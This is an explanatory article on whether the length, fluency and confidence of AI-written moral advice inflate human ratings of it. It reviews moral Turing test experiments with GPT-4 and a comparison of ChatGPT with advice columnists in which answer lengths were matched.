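# How Length, Fluency and Confidence Distort Human Ratings of AI Moral Advice

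## What a rating of moral advice measures

Researchers have begun asking people to compare moral advice from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with advice from human writers. In several experiments, people who did not know which text was which rated the model's as wiser, more trustworthy or more virtuous. The model's text also tended to be longer and smoother than the human's, and to express confidence differently, so the ratings may measure the writing as well as the advice. Most of these experiments used models released between 2022 and 2024, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, but the measurement problem applies to any model.

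In a typical rating task, a rater (a person who scores texts or chooses between them) reads a short text about a man who wants money for drugs, follows a passer-by to an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The rater then sees two answers, side by side, to the question of why this act is or is not wrong. Response A calls it wrong because it hurt an innocent man, whether or not the robber fired, and because the robber's intentions were bad from the start. Response B also calls it wrong, citing the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy and the cycle of addiction that the stolen money would feed. The rater answers questions such as "Which responder is more morally virtuous?" by picking A, B or "no preference". *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used this item to compare GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with university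 undergraduates. An undergraduate wrote A and GPT-4 produced B.

The two responses reach the same verdict but differ in almost everything else, including their reasons, vocabulary and length. The rater must respond to all these differences with a single click.

At this stage of the experiment, the raters did not know that a computer had written any of the passages. This method, called blind rating, keeps raters' attitudes to computers from affecting their scores as long as they don't suspect that a computer was involved. Even a wrong guess about who wrote a text may affect its score.

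Ratings come in two main formats. On a scale, the rater gives each text a number, for instance from 1 to 7 for trustworthiness. In a paired choice, the rater sees two texts and picks one. Paired choices are quicker and often pick up finer differences. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared paired choices with scoring against a detailed checklist, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote answers to each task at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers judged them in one of the two ways. The average rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 means a perfect match, was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for checklist scores. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a checklist.

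Raters can also end up comparing answers they were asked to score separately. *MORABLES* (2025), which tests whether models can state the moral of a fable, asked participants to assess each candidate moral on its own. For one fable, participants favoured the more detailed and discursive candidates even though all of them were correct and close in meaning to the original. The suggested explanation is that participants were comparing the candidates.

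### The comparative moral Turing test

The idea of asking judges which of two agents is more moral predates language models. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its replies from a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), considered a version restricted to conversation about morality. They then described a variant that tests conduct instead of talk. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine, with anything that would identify the agent removed. The flaw in this variant is that a machine that consistently behaved better than people would be easy to spot, and so would fail.

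Their solution was the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says whether one agent is less moral than the other instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes if judges do not find it the less moral of the two. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, set a stricter standard. They reasoned that people are fallible and want machines that are not, so they interpreted the comparative test as a judgment of which agent is unfailingly more moral across a range of situations. They also valued a moral Turing test because it might test principles for evaluating actions, whereas Turing's original tested skills of articulation.

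Experiments with language models have brought articulation back into the moral Turing test. Aharoni and colleagues gave their judges short written explanations of why an act is wrong, so each judge saw the moral reasoning and the prose together. Thomas and Hussain (2023) object in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that no version of the test measures moral conduct, since someone can be very good at saying that helping others is right and never help anyone. That objection is serious if the question is whether a machine is a moral agent, but it matters less for advice, because a person who asks a chatbot for advice receives only text. Judges still see the advice only through its wording, which is a narrower problem.

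### Ratings in place of an answer key

Anyone can check a sum against the correct result. Most moral questions have no answer key, and so researchers turn to approval, either from lay raters, who have no training in ethics, or from experts. They treat this approval as evidence of reflective endorsement, the approval that would survive informed and careful thought. Yang and colleagues describe the same predicament in law, where each way of measuring quality is itself a definition of quality and nothing independent exists to check it against. Agreement among raters does not solve this, because raters can converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality. (Their lawyers matched the majority choice of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, where chance would give 50%.)

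Developers also use ratings to train language models. They turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a reward signal, which training maximises. If raters favour longer or smoother answers, later models will tend to produce them.

A quick rating may not reflect what the same person would think a month later, and some researchers have tried to narrow the gap. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which covers human and AI replies to online requests for advice about well-being, expert raters first scored how far they agreed with six statements on matters such as clarity, tone and over-pleasing. They then ranked the replies, in part by imagining that the asker would follow the advice consistently over the next few months. The raters in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) predicted which advice the asker would most want at that moment, a question that favours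 comfort and validation. Truth and accountability, which cover risks, responsibilities and trade-offs, formed a separate criterion, and the preregistered analysis plan ruled out a single composite score. Both designs still rely on a third party's prediction about someone else's life, but they make clear that "better advice" covers several questions and that the same text can rate well on one and poorly on another.

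### Length, fluency and expressed confidence

A piece of advice has both substance and style. Its substance is its verdict, the considerations it raises and the reasons that link them. Its style is how it presents these, including layout and tone. Three features of style matter most here. Length is the number of words or characters. Fluency is how easily the text reads, which depends on smooth sentences, correct grammar and clear order. Expressed confidence is how sure the text sounds, whatever the grounds for its claims. Hedging, such as "it may depend on", lowers expressed confidence.

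Suppose a man discovers that a colleague, who is also a friend, has been filing false expense claims, and asks what to do. One answer reads:

> Maybe talk to him first, he's your friend and should get a chance to fix it. Other people are paying for this though. So if he doesn't stop I think you should probably report him.

Another reads:

> You should speak to your colleague first. He is your friend, and he deserves the chance to put things right himself. But what he has done is hurting other people, and if he does not stop, you must report him.

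Both answers give the same verdict (talk first, then report) and the same two reasons, friendship and the harm to others. The second answer is longer, at 53 words to the first one's 35, and it reads more smoothly and sounds more confident. Length, fluency and confidence can each change without the others. Deleting "maybe", "I think" and "probably" from the first answer would make it sound more confident and barely change anything else. Fixing its run-on opening sentence would improve only its fluency. Cutting the ten words "At the same time, it is important to recognise that" from the second answer would shorten it without weakening its argument.

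Confidence is harder to separate from substance than length or fluency is. If a case is close, the word "probably" describes it accurately, and an editor who removes the word changes the advice.

### When length is part of quality

Suppose a third answer adds that the finance department may blame the false claims on somebody innocent, so the talk with the friend should not wait. This answer is longer than the first, but it is also better because it adds a relevant consideration, so a rater who prefers it is responding to the substance.

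Length can raise ratings in two ways. In the first, raters take a long answer as a sign of effort or knowledge and score it higher, even though it contains no further reasons. Length is then a confound, a difference between two sets of texts, other than the one under study, that could explain why raters prefer one set. In the second, the writer has thought of more that matters, which takes more words to say and also earns a higher score. Longer answers get better ratings in both cases, but adjusting for length corrects an error in the first case and removes credit for part of what makes the advice good in the second.

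When Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare answers, the answers meant to be better were also longer, as one might expect in legal work, where quality often depends on attention to edge cases and detail. For 300 further comparisons, they regenerated the weaker answer to be the longer of the two and asked returning lawyers to choose again. Assuming that being longer helps the better answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, they estimated that about 66% of the better answer's original advantage over chance was associated with length. They rightly don't attribute all of this to bias, since the weaker answers may also have gained content when they were rewritten at greater length.

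When raters' choices can be compared with an outside standard, longer answers are not reliably better. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which examined answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but preference was negatively associated with the criteria that matter for patient safety. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the effect of length from models of human preference, but leaves open whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero. People often want detail and sometimes ask for it. Moral advice has no agreed counterpart to a patient-safety criterion, so a researcher who finds that raters like longer advice cannot tell from that fact alone whether they valued the added detail or the length itself.

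### Why psychologists would expect a bias

Researchers have separately studied how people respond to advisers who sound confident. The predictions about length and fluency come from older experiments on persuasion and reading.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo held that people form opinions either by thinking through the arguments (the central route) or, when they lack the motivation or ability to do so, by relying on cues (the peripheral route). Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the number of arguments, whatever their quality, among these cues. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the strength of the arguments and the expertise of their source. The strength of the arguments swayed participants when the issue was personally relevant to them, and the source's expertise did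 when it was not.

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested how the number and quality of arguments affect persuasion. According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and the number of arguments"), participants read a case for introducing a graduation exam and learned that it would start either the following year or in ten years. The case contained three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. People who expected the exam in ten years responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. People who expected it the next year responded to quality and not to number, and extra arguments helped when they were strong and backfired when they were weak. *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites the result to support the idea that people use a rule of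 thumb that long messages are strong ones.

Applying this to moral advice is an inference, though a natural one. A paid volunteer judging a stranger's dilemma has about as little at stake as a student whose exam is ten years off, and should be similarly open to being swayed by length. The person who has the dilemma is closer to the student facing the exam next year, and might well count padding against the advice. Ratings by strangers could therefore overstate how much people in real difficulty value long answers.

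Later work supports parts of this theory. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) notes that many studies reused Petty and Cacioppo's materials and confirmed that strong arguments persuade highly involved people more than weak ones. Large replications have concentrated on a related 1983 experiment, which found that argument strength mattered more to people who enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that the Many Labs 3 project repeated this experiment with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments were again more persuasive, an effect that accounted for about 3% of the variance, but argument strength did not matter more to people who enjoy thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, a study with a revised procedure and 1,219 participants at nine sites, did find that difference,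 although it was much smaller than in the original. None of these replications varied the number of arguments, so the finding that bears most directly on length has less support than the theory as a whole.

The marketing scholar Charles Areni points out that this tradition defines a strong argument as one that drew mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, so its measure of quality is itself a rating. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role* describes a finding that people's prior beliefs affect how good an argument seems more than its actual quality does, and a 2024 replication again found that participants preferred arguments they already agreed with. A high score for moral advice may therefore partly reflect the rater's agreement with the verdict.

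The best-known work on fluency is Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer ran five experiments to test whether this works. In the first, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in personal statements by applicants to graduate school with their longest thesaurus synonyms, either throughout or in every third case. Seventy-one students each read one version and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 to 7, the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately altered versions −0.17 and the heavily altered ones −2.1. Two further experiments had similar results. Readers rated the author as more intelligent when they read the plainer of two translations of Descartes, even when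 they knew that the author was Descartes. Simplifying a sociology abstract raised its author's rated intelligence from 4.26 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale.

His explanation is that long words make a text harder to read, and readers blame the difficulty on the author. To test this, he kept the words the same and changed the font. Readers rated the author's intelligence 4.04 when the essay was in a hard-to-read font and 4.50 when it was in Times New Roman.

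The evidence for this well-known result is thin. The participants were all Stanford undergraduates, with 27 to 85 in each experiment, and several results are only borderline significant. Oppenheimer reports the first experiment's main effect as significant at the 0.05 level, but the test statistic he gives corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, and the font result is significant only on a one-tailed test. Direct replications are hard to find. Oppenheimer also warns that experts might react differently to jargon, and that a long word is sometimes the right one.

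In Oppenheimer's last experiment, some participants read an essay printed with low toner, which made it hard to read for an obvious reason. They rated its author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer thinks they noticed the irrelevant difficulty, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. The finding is tentative because there were only 27 participants, but it suggests that raters who are told to ignore style, or who know that one answer is more polished, may also overcorrect and rate the polished answer too low.

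## GPT-4 against undergraduates, and the dispute over style

The experiment with the two robbery passages appeared in *Scientific Reports* in April 2024. As far as Aharoni and colleagues knew, nobody had systematically run either the moral Turing test or its comparative form before. They chose GPT-4 because it had a reputation as the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, and they preregistered two predictions. They expected raters who did not know the source to prefer GPT-4's passages to students' passages, and raters who knew a computer had produced half of the passages to be unable to tell which ones. The results supported only the first prediction.

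In November 2025 the same journal published a response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. According to its title, GPT-4 owed its advantage to style. Whether this is plausible depends largely on how Aharoni's group made the passages, because their choices determined which stylistic differences the raters could see.

### The ten pairs of passages

Each passage explains why an act is or is not wrong. Five of the ten acts are moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, hitting a pizza boy or shooting a dog. Moral transgressions typically harm someone, and people judge them wrong whatever the authorities say. The other five acts only break a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

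None of the ten cases is hard, and none of the passages gives advice. Dolan (2024) blurred this in a story for the news site PsyPost, *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, by saying that the participants faced moral dilemmas. The distinction matters for the argument about style because almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so two passages about it will differ mainly in their reasons and their prose. Wording probably influences such a choice more than it would if the passages recommended different courses of action.

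The human passages came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained "in a few sentences" why they thought each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters checked that each answer had at least 150 characters, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason. They also rated how much they agreed with each answer and how good they thought it was. The ten highest-ranked passages went into the experiment. They averaged 324 characters and ranged from 192 to 560.

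GPT-4 received the same scenarios and question, and the researchers kept its first answer each time. This favoured the students, because the best work from a group of them was compared with a single attempt by the model. Still, the students were beginners in philosophy writing a few sentences each. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that passages by graduate students or faculty in philosophy would be a harder test.

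GPT-4's original answers were much longer than the students', and the researchers recognised that this could bias both the quality ratings and the guesses about who wrote each answer. They therefore told the model to answer as directly as possible in no more than 600 characters. The new passages still averaged 405 characters, 25% more than the students' average. Even GPT-4's shortest passage, at 331 characters, was longer than the average student passage, although a student wrote the longest one. In the robbery pair, GPT-4's passage has 58 words and the student's has 46.

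They could have asked for still shorter answers but decided against it. Their reason was that people rarely hold a chatbot to a specific word count, so answers forced to a set length might not represent the model's ordinary tone. This is a sensible reason in a study of what chatbot users actually read. The 600-character limit had already moved the answers away from what users read, though, and it did so without closing the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people rate GPT-4's usual answers, and it doesn't rule out length as an explanation either. (An experiment that did match length, with ChatGPT against professional advice columnists, still found a preference for the model.)

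The researchers made three more changes to reduce differences in form. They corrected grammatical errors in both sets of passages, using Grammarly and the lead researcher's judgment. They deleted phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sets. They also varied the line spacing on the screen so that the two passages in a pair looked closer in length.

Correcting grammar removes one difference in fluency, but it does not change a writer's vocabulary or sentence structure. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) compared human and model texts on a standard set of lexical, grammatical and rhetorical features and found systematic differences. The differences persisted in larger models and were greater in models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, than in models without that tuning. In the robbery pair, for example, proofreading would not remove the contrast between the student's statement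 that the robber "hurt an innocent man" and GPT-4's phrase "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy".

Almost all of GPT-4's answers began with "In my opinion", and the researchers deleted the phrase so that raters would attend to the content of the passages and not to a telltale opening. But the phrase is also a mild hedge, so deleting it made nearly every GPT-4 passage sound more confident. GPT-4 was also told to answer as directly as possible, an instruction the students did not receive, and this probably had the same effect. The raters may therefore have been comparing the students with a more assertive GPT-4 than an ordinary user would have encountered in 2023 or 2024.

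### The raters and their task

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a paid survey site, and balanced the sample to represent the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who consented, 299 finished the survey, the number given in the article's abstract. Thirteen of them failed a simple check, such as naming the colours of the American flag, leaving 286. Their average age was 47, and about half had at least a bachelor's degree. Most had little recent experience with chatbots. Asked how much they had talked to one in the past 30 days, they averaged 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 5.

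Every rater answered ten questions about each of the ten pairs, making a hundred choices before the second half of the survey, and was paid three dollars in total. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that cues such as length count for more under low-stakes conditions like these. The attention checks show that the raters were paying some attention, but not how carefully they compared the reasons.

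After the hundred choices, the survey asked who had written the passages. The options were high school students, undergraduates, graduate students in philosophy, and "some other source", which the rater could specify. The researchers left AI off the list to avoid suggesting it. Only seven people (2.5%) named AI, and 153 chose undergraduates.

The few who named AI must have suspected it on their own. The answers of the many who did not are harder to interpret, because someone with a vague suspicion could easily have picked one of the human groups on the list. If some of the 286 did suspect a computer, GPT-4's measured advantage is more likely too small than too large. In experiments with moral judgments from older GPT-3.5 models, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people agreed less with judgments they believed came from an AI, whoever had really written them.

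### Scores on the ten questions

Choosing GPT-4's passage counted as −1, choosing the student's as +1 and "no preference" as 0. Each rater's score on a question is the sum over the ten pairs, so it ranges from −10 to +10, and a negative score means the rater favoured GPT-4. The researchers reversed the scoring for "emotional" and "biased", so a negative score there means the rater found GPT-4's passages less emotional or less biased. The last column gives Cohen's d, which is each mean divided by its standard deviation.

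| Question | Mean score | Standard deviation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −2.96 | 2.63 | −1.13 |
| Rational | −2.40 | 2.80 | −0.86 |
| Agreement | −2.10 | 2.83 | −0.74 |
| Trustworthy | −1.54 | 2.29 | −0.67 |
| Virtuous | −1.17 | 2.36 | −0.50 |
| Fair | −1.12 | 2.50 | −0.45 |
| Better person | −1.08 | 2.39 | −0.45 |
| Emotional (reversed) | −0.34 | 2.96 | −0.11 |
| Biased (reversed) | −0.21 | 1.96 | −0.11 |
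| Compassionate | 0.01 | 2.85 | 0.00 |

The first seven differences are statistically significant and the last three are not, after a correction for running ten tests. (The journal prints the mean for bias as −21, which the scale does not allow, and the preprint by Aharoni and colleagues has −2.1. Only −0.21 fits the reported test. The preprint also has −0.1 for compassion, which is still close to zero.)

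The researchers averaged each rater's answers to the ten questions into an overall score, and the median score was −1.40. They tested the scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the raters by how far their scores lie from zero and checks whether the high ranks fall mostly on one side. The effect size was r = −0.64, which is large by the usual conventions.

This number is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of raters, so it mainly reflects how consistently raters preferred GPT-4, and much less how strongly. The preference was moderate. If a rater with the median score had always picked one passage or the other, they would have chosen GPT-4's in about 5.7 of the ten pairs. The same calculation gives 6.5 for intelligence, where GPT-4's advantage was greatest, and 5.6 for virtue.

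The statistics also treat the ten pairs as fixed. With 286 raters, the study gives good evidence of how other Americans would have judged these twenty passages, but much weaker evidence about other passages by GPT-4 or by students, because there were only ten of each. A pair in which everyone chose GPT-4's passage would add −1 to the mean, so one or two weak student passages could produce most of GPT-4's advantage in virtue. The researchers acknowledge that a model's output varies between attempts and with the wording of the prompt, and they recommend sampling several answers and several models.

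GPT-4 had an advantage in both kinds of scenario. On a scale from −5 to +5, where negative scores favor GPT-4, the median overall score was −0.90 for the five moral transgressions and −0.40 for the five breaches of convention (the journal omits the decimal points, which the preprint includes). The difference was significant (r = 0.35). Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its moral verdicts more impartially and with more nuance than the students did. If so, part of its advantage lies in substance. Style could explain the larger advantage on moral transgressions only if GPT-4's passages differed more from the students' in style when the topic was robbery than when it was table manners. That is possible, and with five scenarios of each kind it could happen by chance.

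### More intelligent but no more compassionate

Across the ten questions, GPT-4's advantage is largest for intelligence and rationality, roughly half as large for virtue, fairness and being a better person, and absent for compassion. This is broadly the pattern we would expect if style influenced the ratings. Orderly prose is evidence of education and verbal skill, but only weak evidence that the writer cares about other people. Oppenheimer's experiments also suggest that people judge an author to be more intelligent when the text is easier to read.

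A style explanation also has to account for GPT-4's smaller advantages in virtue and trustworthiness, usually by a halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the scores on others. The ten ratings did tend to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.824 out of a maximum of 1), and a rater who found GPT-4's passages clever tended to find them trustworthy too.

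But better reasons would produce much the same pattern. A passage that identifies the right a robber has violated, and then a further harm that the stolen money will cause, may seem more intelligent and rational because its reasoning is better, without necessarily seeming more compassionate. The score for agreement, the third largest, is equally ambiguous. Raters may have agreed more because GPT-4's reasons were more convincing or because its text was smoother.

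Oppenheimer's results on needlessly long words also fit these ratings poorly. In the robbery pair, GPT-4's passage has the heavier vocabulary ("intimidation", "consequences", "perpetuates"), yet raters found GPT-4 more intelligent across the ten pairs. If style produced this result, plain wording was probably not the cause, and length, formality or a tidy order of points are better candidates.

The average compassion score of 0 could come from raters who had no preference or from a group split evenly between strong preferences in each direction. The standard deviation was 2.85, among the largest in the table, so the raters were divided. A cool, formal tone might have lowered GPT-4's compassion ratings while its generally good impression raised them, but the published averages cannot show whether this happened.

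Aharoni and colleagues read the pattern differently. They note that psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and that clinicians describe psychopaths as knowing the words but not the music. They see an analogy with GPT-4, which scored highly for rationality and intelligence but not for emotion or compassion. The ratings only partly support the analogy, because raters did not find GPT-4's passages less compassionate than the students', which were the best from a group of 68 undergraduates.

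### Guessing which passage came from the computer

In the second half of the survey, the raters learned that a chatbot had generated one passage in each pair. They saw the ten pairs again and guessed which passage was the chatbot's. About 71% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 80.1% of the raters were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58% for the scenario about setting a fire to 82% for the one about trying on a shirt in a store. It was significantly above chance for every pair except the fire.

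The researchers had not asked GPT-4 to imitate a person, and they thought that asking it to might make it harder to detect. Garcia and colleagues note that AI text rewritten to look human has sometimes seemed more human than text written by people. The raters also had an advantage over most readers, because they had just answered a hundred questions about the same passages.

Aharoni and colleagues propose that raters may have identified GPT-4 by its quality, taking the better passage for the computer's. Their data offer little support for this. Raters identified the computer slightly more often in the convention scenarios (about 73% of the time) than in the moral ones (about 70%), even though GPT-4's advantage in quality was smaller in the convention scenarios. The difference in accuracy is small, but it is the opposite of what their proposal implies.

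The survey then asked how the human and computer passages seemed to differ, and raters could choose more than one answer. Word choice and length were the most common answers, each chosen by 201 of the 286 raters (70.28%). Emotionality followed with 58%, rationality with 48%, variety of reasons and clarity with about 40% each, and grammar with 37%.

These figures do not measure whether style explained the ratings. The raters ticked these boxes after learning that a chatbot was involved and looking through the passages for signs of it. They were asked how the texts differed, not why they had preferred one passage in the first half. A rater could notice that a passage was longer but prefer it for its argument, or prefer it because it was longer without noticing its length.

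Some answers may also reflect ideas about how chatbots write. More than a third of the raters ticked grammar, although the researchers had corrected grammatical errors in both sets. Perhaps the raters meant sentence structure, or perhaps they expected a computer's grammar to be different and so remembered it that way. The figure for length is easier to trust, because the passages did differ in length. The adjusted line spacing apparently failed to hide this, at least from people who were looking for differences.

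Raters also explained each guess in their own words. Two coders sorted these comments into themes, including whether the computer's passage was more formal, longer or more thorough. The coders agreed well enough to analyse only one theme, whether the passage was more rational or more emotional. 68.2% of raters described the computer's passage as the more rational at least once. Coding for formality and length, the themes most directly related to style, was too unreliable to use.

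### The 2025 response

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* appeared in *Scientific Reports* on 7 November 2025, after peer review. Its abstract summarises the 2024 experiment. Its conclusion, given in the title, is the causal claim that GPT-4 seemed morally superior because of the language of its passages.

Aharoni's group had discussed style, but mainly to explain the guesses about the source. They considered the quality ratings more objective because raters gave them before learning that a computer was involved. But blind raters can still be influenced by length and tone. The title of the response applies the style explanation to the ratings themselves, which challenges the original conclusion more directly. Aharoni's group had already shortened GPT-4's answers partly because they worried that length could bias the quality ratings.

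The 2024 materials make it likely that style accounts for some of GPT-4's advantage. The passages still differed in vocabulary and, by a quarter on average, in length, and the editing had removed an opening hedge from nearly all of GPT-4's. The psychological evidence on length and fluency has weaknesses, but it gives some reason to expect these differences to matter.

A stronger version of the claim is that style accounts for all or nearly all of GPT-4's advantage, and that its reasons were no better than the students'. The 2024 ratings can't establish this because the passages differed in both style and reasons. In the robbery pair, for instance, a rater who cares more about the victim's rights than about the robber's intentions has a reason unrelated to wording to choose GPT-4's passage.

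Reanalysing the public 2024 data could help a little. If length drove the ratings, GPT-4's advantage should be greatest in the pairs where its passage was longer by the widest margin, and it should shrink or reverse where the student wrote more. With ten pairs, however, the correlation between the difference in length and GPT-4's advantage would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Even with a strong correlation, it would be unclear whether raters were rewarding length or the extra reasons that came with it.

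The experiments by Garcia and colleagues are some evidence against the strong version. A text's length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted whether participants thought an AI had written it, but not whether they agreed with it. The comparison is imperfect because participants were also trying to identify AI text, which may have led them to treat length as a clue to the author rather than a sign of quality. The experiments also measured agreement, which is only one of the ten qualities that Aharoni's group asked about.

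Part of the dispute is whether style can be separated from content. Aharoni and colleagues concede that this may be hard, because people infer a text's meaning from its wording. "He hurt an innocent man" and "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" could be plain and formal versions of the same complaint. But the second also conveys that the robber overrode the victim's control over his own life, which would be wrong even if the man walked away unharmed. Some raters will have seen this as an extra reason, and others only as more formal wording.

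The researchers suggest that follow-up studies match the passages more closely on features such as length, or avoid language altogether by having people and models express their moral responses as illustrations. Illustrations would remove wording as a factor, but it is hard to see how a drawing could convey a reason as abstract as a right to autonomy. To test the causal claim in the response's title, a study would have to change a passage's style while keeping its reasons the same, and see whether the ratings change.

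If the response is right, the warning at the end of Aharoni and colleagues' article becomes more serious. They worry that people who find a model virtuous and trustworthy may act on its questionable advice without thinking. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for speech that aims to persuade without regard to truth. A model can defend a bad verdict as fluently as a good one, so people who approve of advice for its prose lack the partial protection they would get from judging its reasons, which are worse when the advice is bad. The raters themselves were wary of asking an AI for moral advice. Their average willingness to consider it was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though most of them had just preferred GPT-4's passages to the students'.

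## ChatGPT against advice columnists, with length matched

Aharoni and colleagues shortened GPT-4's passages but did not fully match their length to the students'. An earlier study had matched length. *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with the columnists' in two surveys, first with no limit on GPT-4's length and then with GPT-4 held to the columnist's word count. Together, the surveys are a clear early test of whether length alone explains why raters prefer a model's advice.

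### Two surveys with fifty letters

The researchers picked five questions at random from each of ten well-known advice columns, among them Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. The questions concerned relationships, work, death and everyday manners as well as ethics. In June 2023 they gave each question to GPT-4 in a fresh session, asked it only to respond, and kept its first answer. They removed phrases such as "I am a chatbot" from both sets of answers. Unlike the passages about robbery and T-shirts, these answers give advice, and two answers to the same letter can recommend different things.

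Earlier studies had compared ChatGPT with physicians answering strangers' questions online. Howe and colleagues thought those comparisons were unfair tests of empathy, because the physicians in one study averaged only 52 words per answer and were mostly trying to convey medical facts. The researchers reasoned that advice columnists at least try to sound empathetic.

The first survey had 404 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 402 of them gave usable data. Each person read one letter with both answers, unlabelled, and chose which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better. Participants then learned that a computer had written one of the answers and were asked which. Finally, they said whether they would want a human or a computer to answer a written question about a dilemma of their own.

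Raters who see only one pair avoid the fatigue of making a hundred choices, but they also cannot learn the model's habits from one pair to the next. That may be one reason only 54% identified the computer's answer, which is not reliably better than chance, whereas Aharoni's raters usually guessed right.

Most participants chose ChatGPT's answer on all five questions. But its answers averaged 280.9 words and the columnists' 142.2, so the researchers ran a second survey with 401 new participants (400 usable). They asked GPT-4 to respond "in less than X words", where X was the length of the columnist's answer, which brought ChatGPT's average down to 143.2 words. Most participants again chose ChatGPT's answer on all five questions, and 49% correctly identified which answer came from the computer.

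### How far the preference shrank

If length fully explained the preference for ChatGPT, its share of the choices should have fallen to about half in the second survey. The article shows the shares only in a chart and otherwise reports test statistics. In The Conversation's *Move over agony aunt* (2023), the researchers put the preference for ChatGPT at "about three-quarters". The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT gives better advice* put the shares at about 70 to 85% in the first survey and slightly lower in the second.

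The test statistics allow a closer estimate. Each t-value is the distance between ChatGPT's share and 50%, divided by the standard error, which measures how much the share would vary by chance from one sample to another. For the second survey the researchers used an ordinary t-test on 400 people, so the calculation can run backwards:

share = 0.5 + 0.5 × t / √(399 + t²)

As a check, the formula converts the t-value of 19.0 for wanting a human to answer into 84.5%, and the article reports 85%. The same formula, adjusted for 402 people, gives a minimum for the first survey.

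| Which answer was … | Survey 1: t | Survey 1: share for ChatGPT | Survey 2: t | Survey 2: share for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more balanced | 14.1 | at least 79% | 11.8 | 75% |
| more complete | 15.5 | at least 81% | 12.8 | 77% |
| more empathetic | 12.1 | at least 76% | 8.2 | 69% |
| more helpful | 13.2 | at least 78% | 10.8 | 74% |
| better | 12.6 | at least 77% | 10.2 | 73% |

The two surveys' t-values are not directly comparable, because the researchers calculated the standard errors differently. The t-value for "better" fell by about a fifth, from 12.6 to 10.2, but ChatGPT's lead did not necessarily fall by a fifth. About eight people judged each letter, and judgments of the same two answers are not fully independent. In the first survey the researchers allowed for this with a mixed-effects model, in which some dilemmas can favour ChatGPT more than others. In the second they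 did not. The first method usually produces a larger standard error, and so a smaller t-value for the same share. In the first survey, for instance, the 77% who wanted a human to answer them gave a t-value of 11.3, but the second survey's method would have given about 13. The change of method therefore makes any drop between the surveys look smaller. It is also why the first survey's shares in the table are minimums.

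Neither analysis was the planned one. Howe planned simple binomial tests for the first survey, *ChatGPT* (Howe, 2023), but the team abandoned them after realising that they didn't account for raters judging the same dilemmas. Howe did plan to use the mixed-effects model for the second, *ChatGPT Survey 2* (Howe, 2023), but the software warned that the fit was close to singular. Such a warning usually means that the model found hardly any variation between dilemmas, in which case the simpler test loses little and ChatGPT's lead would be spread fairly evenly over the fifty letters. With only eight raters per letter, though, the model could easily miss moderate differences between letters.

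The shares suggest a drop of at least four percentage points on "better" and seven on empathy. Length may well matter more for empathy, since acknowledging someone's feelings takes words, and Howe and colleagues remark that a very brief reply can seem curt. But these drops are hard to interpret because the researchers compared two separate groups instead of assigning people at random to long or short answers. The share who wanted a human to answer their own dilemma also rose, from 77% to 85%, though that question has no obvious connection with length. If some other difference between the groups caused that rise, it could also have caused the drops of four to seven points.

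### What equal averages leave open

The second survey shows that length isn't the whole explanation. Even allowing for sampling error, about 68% to 77% of similar participants would call ChatGPT's answer better when the average lengths are equal. Length may still have some effect, though, and the remaining preference may not be for substance.

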